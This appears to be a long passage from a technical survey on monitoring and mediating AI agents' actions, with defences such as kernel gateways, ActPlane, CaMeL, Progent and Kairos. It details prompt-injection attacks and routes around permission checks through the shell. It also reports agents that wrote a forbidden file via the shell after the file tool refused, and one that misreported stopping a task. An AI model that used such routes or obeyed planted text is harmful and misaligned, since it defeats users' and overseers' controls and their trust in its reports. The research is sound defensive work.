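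*CONTINUITY* (2026) tests a system in which an action needs a signed permit. When one test opens a direct path around the permit check, the action goes ahead even though every permit and signature on the normal path still works correctly. *Metis* (2026) points out that an agent can often achieve the same effect through several tools with different checks, so a monitor should report which paths it covers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists six kinds of path that a designer has to look for: files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, stored memory and delegation to other agents.

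### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

Many safety checks for agents are libraries that run in the same process as the agent. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows that code in that process can skip the library, overwrite its functions or change its verdict to "allowed". (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used format for agents' tool calls.) Son moves the check into the kernel of Anima OS, a research operating system. Its agents run in a sandbox and can reach files, the network and other tools only through a fixed set of kernel functions.

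The gateway in the kernel puts each tool call through six checks. It tests whether the call is well formed, whether the agent's trust level permits the tool, and whether the agent is making too many calls. It then searches for known attack phrases, uses a language model to assess whether the action is dangerous, and applies twelve fixed rules. For the language model check, the gateway compares the scores the model gives to "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word. It blocks the call if confidence in "Dangerous" is above 90%, and allows the call but logs a warning if confidence is between 70% and 90%. If the model is unavailable, the gateway blocks every call.

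Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls and tested the gateway on them. The gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls. The model takes about 358 milliseconds per call, while the other five checks and the log together take 11.3 microseconds.

The first version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths from agents to the system. In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim after a new count found 59 paths:

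| Kind of path | Total | Checked by the gateway | No check needed | Unchecked access to a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

Of the ten paths that need no check, five only read descriptive information and five touch no protected resource. The gateway therefore covers 43 of the 49 paths that need a check, or 88%. The other six are put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg. Judging by these names, a program could use them to read stored data and send it to another program without a check. A sandboxed agent cannot make system calls directly, so the gap mainly affects programs outside the sandbox. Son plans to close the gap in a later version.

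Even the new count excludes bugs in the kernel and in the compiler that enforces the sandbox. The gateway also doesn't inspect data that agents exchange through shared memory. Any such percentage depends on a complete list of paths, and so do hardware designs. SeCloak, for example, cannot block a microphone that is missing from its device tree. Similarly, a Bluetooth headset's audio reaches the phone through the radio and bypasses the circuit that guards the built-in microphone.

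### When one tool refuses and another complies

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly for missing protections. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, and the title refers to how an agent runs whatever its model outputs with the user's full authority by default. The study checked whether AI agents have equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 mechanisms had an equivalent that works in essentially the same way, while 14 had one that works differently and 65 had none. The remaining 26 had an equivalent, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses.

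Most of these verdicts rest on the team's analysis of documentation and design. The team tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three command-line coding agents. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. The other two mechanisms had seemed to be missing but turned out to exist in a weak form.

Access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole agent. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but with approvals switched off, shell commands in all three agents could write there. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but shell commands did not. In their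 stricter modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

In other experiments, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running. A recorder that an assistant had started as a background task could therefore keep running after the meeting, although a hardware mediator with its own timer would cut off the sound. All three agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user. The experiments used one model and specific versions of the agents, usually with five runs per test, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how often attackers could exploit them.

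Li and colleagues also explain why a rule in the prompt, such as "stay in this directory", cannot be a reference monitor:

- The model may not follow the rule, so the rule does not apply to every access.
- The rule is part of the same text as untrusted data, and an instruction in that data can override it.
- The rule's effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect well enough to verify it.

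Training a model to prioritise the user's instructions over text from other sources makes the rule harder to bypass, but Li and colleagues rate this defence as neither tamper-proof nor verifiable. A reliable check has to run outside the model and cover the shell and every other tool that can produce the same effect.

### Checking actions in the kernel

A monitor that examines tool calls can also miss actions inside a script. Suppose a project forbids committing code before the tests have passed. The agent writes a script that contains the commit command, then asks to run it. The tool call contains only the script's name, so the monitor does not detect the commit. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) similarly notes that when a monitor wraps each tool separately, a single unwrapped tool is enough to bypass it.

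*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the Linux kernel using eBPF, a feature that runs small programs at chosen points in the kernel. It runs the check when a process starts another program, opens or changes a file, or connects to the network. The script has to start the real commit program at some point, and ActPlane can stop it then.

ActPlane also attaches labels to data. A process that reads a file of passwords receives a label, which spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then block any process with that label from connecting to the network, even if a different program tries to connect much later.

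Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 agent sessions based on 38 rules from real projects. It detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, compared with 34–40% for three systems that check tool calls. Those three systems handled almost no cases correctly when the violation was hidden in a helper file. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules, nearly always because a language model had translated a rule too broadly.

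With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they do not include the time needed to handle a violation.

Checks in the kernel miss some paths too. In a separate safety test, agents without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106 of 361 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these actions. Some of the 28 it missed involved harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane does not inspect. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside another service, where ActPlane had no check. Adding an outsider to an online calendar entry is a similar change.

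*AgentBouncer* (2026) also checks system calls, but it uses a language model to decide whether unusual accesses are safe and necessary for the task. It stores each decision for the rest of the run. It can also extend a permission from one file to its whole folder, so later accesses there pass without a new decision.

ActPlane assumes that the kernel is intact, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove ActPlane's checks. A hardware mediator would survive such an attack but, like SeCloak's secure kernel, may lack information about which program is making a request and what that program did before. Airlock's checks also survive an attack on the agent's kernel, but they cover only files and network connections.

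### What a security proof assumes

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when a monitor can stop injected instructions from leaking data. The analysis covers agents that follow a plan written before they read any untrusted content. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in the content it reads. The real agent is "relatively secure" if the attacker can learn from it only what the imaginary agent could also reveal.

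One result, the fence theorem, concerns a monitor that withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Dongol proves that such an agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing. The proof requires that each injected instruction causes only one tool call and that the moments when the model obeys do not depend on secrets. The theorems also need seven assumptions about the system around the agent. The last column of the table applies these assumptions to hardware:

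| Assumption | What it requires | Can a hardware mediator supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted program carries out the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps | Yes, if that program runs in a protected area that the model cannot alter |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted content only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time | Only for devices and memory behind the mediator |
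| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | Only for content that arrives through the mediator |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot notice a refusal | In part: the mediator can refuse quietly, but other software may report the error |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | In part: isolation hides memory, but timing or shared caches may leak information |
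| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content | Only for memory that the mediator can erase |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted input | Yes for a protected button, but not for a shared calendar |

Dongol gives a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations as an example of an untrusted source, and the meeting assistant has this same weakness. Dongol also warns that the assumptions fail if an agent carries memory between sessions or uses a browser that the monitor does not control. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes how silent denials can fail because the refusals themselves leak information. The paper proposes a monitor that achieves complete mediation on the assumption that the agent has no other route to its tools.

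Even if all seven assumptions held, the theorem would not cover the meeting assistant as described so far, because its model chooses every tool call. A developer would first have to give the assistant a fixed plan. With a fence in place, the monitor would then withdraw the calendar tool as soon as the assistant read the invitation, so the assistant could not save the decisions. Dongol acknowledges that relative security does not measure this loss, since a monitor that refuses every request also counts as secure.

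The user could instead approve the exact calendar entry. Dongol shows that approving exact content can prevent leaks through what the agent sends, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

### Other routes to the same conversation

Suppose the meeting is an hour-long video call, and the user lets the assistant use the microphone for only the first ten minutes. The mediator stops the microphone on time and logs a ten-minute recording, but the video-call app saves the whole hour. The assistant has permission to read the user's files, so it can open the app's recording and learn what people said in the other fifty minutes.

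| Where the conversation is | How the assistant could reach it | What a microphone mediator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Request to record | The request, which it can refuse |
| Saved recording | Open a file or download it from the video-call service | Nothing |
| Transcript | Open a file, an e-mail or a shared document | Nothing |
| Screenshot | Read captions or notes from an image | Nothing |
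| The assistant's memory | Use text that is already in the model's input | Nothing |

The microphone mediator met Anderson's first requirement for the microphone, because every access passed through the mediator. But the user wanted to protect the conversation, which also exists in places the mediator does not guard.

A designer can put more of these places behind a mediator. Airlock's file service could check the assistant's request to open the recording, but it would need a rule that links the file to the ten-minute limit. Labels such as ActPlane's could provide that link for copies made on the same computer, because a file the recorder writes would inherit a label from the microphone. A recording that another participant made and later shared would arrive without the label.

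The assistant's memory is the hardest place to control, because the model can use text already in its input without making a request that a monitor could check. Li and colleagues found that web content remained in the agents' session records after the task in all 15 runs. When they deleted a note that an agent had written, the note's text also remained in the session record. A user who deletes the recording and the transcript could therefore still leave the confidential part of the meeting in a file that the assistant may load when it next resumes the session.

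A mediator can at least limit copies of the data it releases itself. It can send the audio only to a protected speech-to-text program, keep the transcript in the assistant's protected area, and erase that area when the task ends. But this works only if the assistant has not already written the text elsewhere, such as in the calendar entry the user asked for.

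## Permitted requests that serve the wrong purpose

Even if a designer closes every path around the mediator, a hijacked assistant can still do harm through requests that the rules allow. How the assistant will use a sensor reading depends on all the input its model has received so far, none of which appears in the request.

### Two requests that look the same

An assistant might read the calendar and then request the microphone because the user told it to record the first ten minutes of the three o'clock meeting. It might also make the same requests in the same order when the user only asked what the meeting is about, because the invitation contains a planted instruction to record it.

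| What the mediator sees | The user asked for the recording | The invitation asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The assistant's key and fingerprint | The same |
| Sensor | Microphone | The same |
| Duration | 600 seconds | The same |
| Recipient | The phone's speech-to-text program | The same |
| History | One calendar read, no earlier recording | The same |

A deterministic monitor always gives the same answer to the same input. Let H be the history it has recorded and r the fields of the new request. Its decision is then a function M(H, r), which equals either "allow" or "refuse". If H and r are the same in the honest and the hijacked case, then

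M(H honest, r honest) = M(H hijacked, r hijacked).

The monitor must therefore allow both requests or refuse both. Each request also carries a fresh random number, but the mediator generates it independently of the request's purpose, so a rule based on that number would decide at random. A monitor that makes its own random choice is also equally likely to allow either request.

If one such request in a thousand is hijacked, the monitor can either allow it or block it along with the 999 legitimate ones. Better hardware does not help, because this limit applies wherever the monitor runs and however well it resists tampering. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states the same limit for whole sequences of actions. Because of this limit, Airlock's guarantees do not cover the intent behind permitted actions.

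The argument covers only hijacked requests that match honest ones in every field, and many attacks produce requests that differ. In an example from David and colleagues, an agent tests a client's website for weaknesses, and a page on the site tells it to send its findings to a stranger's address. The monitor blocks the message because the address is outside the agreed scope, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. A defence can therefore improve by checking something that differs between honest and hijacked requests, such as where an address came from, what the user asked for, or what the agent does next.

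### Android agents misled by what is on the screen

Two studies from 2026 tested agents that operate Android apps by reading the screen and tapping. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues examined MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which rely mainly on accessibility data, a structured description of the screen that Android provides for tools such as screen readers. The team planted text in nine kinds of content, including notifications, web pages, notes and calendar entries. In eight of them, the text told the agent to leave its task, look up the phone's build number and report it. Reporting the number is harmless, but it would show that someone else had taken control of the agent.

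The team ran 340 trials with MobileRun and 80 with Mobile-Use on physical phones, using two open-weight models. The table gives averages across the kinds of content:

| Agent and model | Completed the planted task | Took at least one unauthorised step |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma4:31B | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| MobileRun, Qwen3.6:35B | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma4:31B | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6:35B | 15.0% | 27.5% |

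One test closely resembles the meeting example. The user asked for a summary of the day's events, and the planted text was in an event's description. MobileRun completed the planted task in 14 of 20 trials with Gemma and 12 of 20 with Qwen. Mobile-Use completed it in 3 of 5 trials with Gemma and 0 of 5 with Qwen, although it took an unauthorised step in 2 of the Qwen trials. Giving MobileRun screenshots as well as accessibility data helped only in some cases.

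The percentages are rough because each configuration had only five trials and all the phones came from one family. They are also weak evidence about commercial models, which Deivasigamani and colleagues did not test. But a user might well ask an agent to open the settings and read the build number, so a monitor with access to only these steps would have had no grounds for flagging them.

The second study, *(A)I Sees What You Don't* by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), tested five open-source agents that run on a computer and use screenshots to control a phone: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. The attacker already had an app on the phone. Each agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, which the team ran 20 times per agent. In one attack, all five agents entered login details into a fake screen in every trial.

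Zhang and colleagues also put text on the screen that people could not see under normal conditions. Six vision models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials. The text was a neutral sentence, and the test measured only whether the models read it, not how often they would obey hidden instructions.

Protecting the camera or the screenshot does not solve this problem. Suppose a mediator signs a camera frame that shows a notice on the meeting-room wall telling AI assistants to forward their notes to a certain address. The picture is accurate and the valid signature proves which camera took it, but the agent still needs to know whether the person who wrote the notice may give it orders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, states more generally that authentication establishes where something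 came from but not whether it is safe.

Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend that agents record which app each piece of screen text came from and whether the user could see it. This is feasible because accessibility data arrives in separate elements. A camera frame isn't divided this way, so a mediator could only mark the whole frame as untrusted.

### Writing a policy for a task set in conversation

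A sufficiently precise policy would refuse many hijacked requests, but such a policy is hard to write for an agent. The developer of an ordinary Android app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no developer who can do this. The user sets the task in conversation and may change it halfway through, so the permissions have to change too.

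Suppose the user says, "Send the notes to everyone who was there." The policy should allow e-mail only to those people, but the assistant has to find out who they are, probably from the same calendar entry that contains the planted instruction. The policy cannot name the recipients until the assistant has read the entry, and a policy written after that may include the attacker's address.

A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is also hard to enforce because what counts as sensitive varies with the situation, whereas a monitor handles file names, addresses and commands. Even experienced developers misjudge which commands could break such a rule. For example, Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it allowed a common network-testing command that an attacker could use to send out secrets.

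A program could translate the user's words into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct translation must allow the same actions as the user's words in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous. The paper lists three unsolved problems: defining the terms that the words refer to, making the comparison reliable, and limiting how far the rules can stray from the words when the match is imperfect. Existing systems usually have a language model write the rules and do not verify the result.

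### A learned classifier as the monitor

Another option is to let a language model judge each request as it arrives, without a formal policy. The model can make distinctions that fixed rules miss, as Son found with Governed MCP.

The model makes it harder to meet Anderson's third requirement, that someone can check the whole monitor. To verify a conventional monitor, an engineer compares its code with a specification of what it should allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that a learned classifier has no specification of which actions it should allow after which histories, so no one can prove it correct. Cryptography also accepts a small chance of failure, but mathematicians can bound that chance under stated assumptions. A classifier's error rate on a test set gives no such bound, because an attacker can search for inputs outside the test set. Making the classifier deterministic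 does not help, since a slightly different input may still get the wrong answer.

A classifier that receives only the microphone request must treat both versions of the afternoon alike, because the request is the same in each. To tell them apart, it has to read the conversation and the invitation, which exposes it to the text that hijacked the assistant.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such classifier on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated sets of apps and 629 cases in which planted text is meant to redirect the agent. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the classifier, which was trained to detect planted instructions, cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 9.5%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 82.7% to 40.1%.

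### Tracking where each value came from

In information-flow control, the system labels data by source and sensitivity and uses the labels to restrict where it may go. Debenedetti and colleagues applied this to agents in 2025 with CaMeL, which builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 that splits the agent into two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads e-mails, web pages and other untrusted content but cannot call tools.

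If the user asks only what the meeting is about, the program contains no recording step, and nothing in the invitation can add one. CaMeL therefore distinguishes the two cases by the user's request, the only input that differs between them.

Planted text can still change a value that the program uses. For example, if the program takes the guests' addresses from the invitation, the text can add an address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. An interpreter runs the program and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. The policy could block the program from sending the meeting's decisions to an address that came only from the invitation.

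When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 38.0% of its tasks when it was not under attack. However, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports comparable task performance with CaMeL, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. Hempel and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system and ran each configuration once. They had nobody available to approve blocked actions, so their figure may overstate the loss for a user who can approve exceptions.

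CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter, the labels, the policies and the user's request all being trustworthy. It also depends on the privileged model writing a sensible plan, since a loose policy could allow a plan to record for an hour. The plan is hard to write if the agent must first discover what the task involves.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), attaches labels to the data that a planning model works with. It can store a tool's result in a named variable, so the planner can pass the result to another tool without reading it. Before each tool call, FIDES uses general policies to check whether the labels permit the call. These policies depend on accurate labels, which someone has to supply. The AgentDojo benchmark has no labels, so the FIDES team inferred them from the task descriptions.

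Labels become less useful once the planner has to read untrusted text itself. Nobody can yet trace which inputs affected a sentence in a model's output, so a cautious system gives the output the labels of everything the model has read, and soon nearly all the output has every label. Hempel and colleagues did not include FIDES in their measurements, but they note that such a system could stop an agent from saving a summary of a paper the user had asked it to download.

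*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by tracking files rather than the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system and observes its system calls. It keeps the changes only if the policy permits all of them.

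Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, blocked every attack it could model in two collections of coding sessions, which contained 199 and 145 hostile sessions before exclusions. It wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless sessions. The excluded attacks either involved untraced programs, such as databases, or broke no rule about the flow of data. The second group includes permitted requests that serve the wrong purpose. Engineers can use the proof assistant Lean to prove that a policy has the properties they want, but they still have to trust the kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and the step that interprets system calls.

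### Permissions for one task

For each task, Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules that limit which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For the meeting, the rules might allow one recording of up to ten minutes and one calendar entry without guests. The model can refine the rules as the task proceeds, but only the user can approve an expansion.

In the AgentDojo comparison, Progent cut the attack success rate to 11.5%, and the agent still completed 78.2% of its tasks when it was not under attack. With Progent, the agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which it discovers what to do as it goes along. The rate was this low because the agent often needed actions that nobody could have predicted from the request.

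Progent relies on the model that writes the rules to be trustworthy. It controls only the declared tools, so it also needs protection against the unmediated paths described earlier. If the rules allow a recording because the user wanted one, Progent cannot distinguish a later request that serves the user's purpose from one that serves a purpose planted by an attacker.

### Kairos: waiting before an action takes effect

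CaMeL and Progent decide whether to allow a request when the agent makes it, but Kairos can delay the decision. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an outsider's guide to setting up a software project. The guide tells it to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so installing one is not evidence of an attack. But when this script runs, it tries to send out the user's private key. Kairos has held the installation back until then, so it can still discard it.

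The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every file or network operation that affects the outside passes through Kairos. It gives one of three answers:

- It refuses an action that an explicit rule forbids.
- It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and its data may go to that destination.
- It holds everything else.

Kairos decides whether a value comes from a trusted source by comparing it with values it has read from that source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. In the calendar entry, notes@outside.example matches the invitation but nothing in the user's request, so Kairos holds the entry. If the user had asked the assistant to invite that address, Kairos could have released it.

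While Kairos holds a file change, the agent sees a copy in which the change has already happened. When Kairos holds an outgoing message, it gives the agent a stand-in reply. It cannot do this for requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the real answer, so those requests need an immediate decision.

An outside judge, called the oracle, later releases or refuses the actions Kairos has held. The oracle can be a person, with the limits of user approval already described, or a language model. It sees the user's task, the origin of each value and what the agent did next. Planted instructions may mislead the oracle because it reads untrusted text, but it can release only held actions and cannot overrule a refusal. These restrictions limit the damage from its mistakes, so a learned classifier can be useful in this role.

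Hempel and colleagues used a language model as the oracle. The next table combines their AgentDojo results for GPT-4.1 with AgentDyn results for GPT-4o. They took the AgentDyn figures for the other defences from that benchmark's own report:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
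|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

The team also tested a strict version of Kairos that refused everything it would otherwise have held. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, and the gain in usefulness comes from holding and the oracle.

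During attacks on AgentDyn, however, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was holding. In another test, an attacker rewrote the planted text up to six times to get past the defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded. In these cases, the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

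Kairos must trust its host computer, the isolation layer, the monitor, the operator's policy and the company that runs the agent's model. An attacker who controls the host could remove Kairos, so on a compromised phone Kairos would need hardware protection like that of Airlock's supervisor. Its value matching also fails if an agent deliberately disguises data, for instance by encoding it. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the team sent the simulated calls directly to Kairos's decision-making software. They timed the real virtual machine separately and measured about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.

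### Rules that a monitor can enforce

To enforce a rule fully, a monitor must prevent every violation without interfering with behaviour that follows the rule. David and colleagues describe when a monitor that can only allow or refuse can do this. The rule must depend only on things the monitor can observe, and every violation must become apparent at a definite point, after which nothing the agent does can correct it. Computer scientists call a rule with the second property a safety property.

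| Rule for the assistant | Monitor that allows or refuses | Monitor that can also hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record for at most ten minutes | Can enforce it | Can enforce it |
| Save the transcript only if you then delete the recording | Cannot | Can, by holding the transcript |
| Save the decisions eventually | Cannot | Cannot make the assistant finish |
| Record only for the user's purposes | Cannot | Cannot, unless later actions reveal the purpose |

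Under the second rule, when the assistant asks to save the transcript, the monitor cannot determine whether the deletion will follow. Allowing the request lets the assistant break the rule by stopping there, while refusing it may block an assistant that was about to comply. A monitor that can hold the transcript avoids both problems by releasing it only after the deletion.

Checking tools before the agent uses them cannot replace a monitor. A tool could run some other program and attempt a forbidden action only if that program finishes. A checker that was always right about such tools could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible. A checker can still be cautious and reject some harmless tools.

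Holding lets the monitor compare longer histories, but the argument about identical requests still applies. Longer histories help only if the honest and the hijacked assistant behave differently before the deadline. Both may make the same requests throughout if the attacker only wants the user's conversation saved in a calendar that the attacker can already read.

The deadline is the moment when someone outside could learn something. The monitor can discard a calendar entry it still holds, but deleting the entry after an outsider has read the decisions does not undo the disclosure. The agent's memory poses a similar problem because Kairos can undo a file change but cannot remove what the model has already read. Refusals also reveal information, as *Causality Laundering* describes.

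### What fits in a small isolated mediator

A coprocessor with a few megabytes of memory or less could run part of each defence:

| Defence | What the mediator could do | What needs more context or memory |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Check a value's recorded sources and readers before releasing data | Run both models and the program that connects them |
| FIDES | Compare a request's labels with a fixed policy | Label everything the planner reads |
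| Progent | Enforce a finished rule, such as one ten-minute recording | Turn the conversation into rules |
| Kairos | Hold a small message or an encryption key | Copy the file system, keep the full history and run the oracle |

Software outside the mediator would supply its labels and rules. That software must run in a protected area and sign them, or a compromised kernel could relabel the attacker's address as the user's. Even signed rules might not match what the user wanted.

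For the meeting, the mediator could hold back the recording by encrypting the audio as it arrives, leaving the encrypted file in the phone's ordinary storage and keeping only the key. It would give the key to the speech-to-text program to release the recording, or erase the key to refuse.

But the assistant needs a transcript to write up the decisions, so the mediator would have to release the key before it could check where the decisions were going. The mediator could instead hold the finished calendar entry, which may be only a kilobyte or two. To do that, it would have to control the assistant's network connection as well as the microphone, and find the guests in the request, as it would for an approval card.
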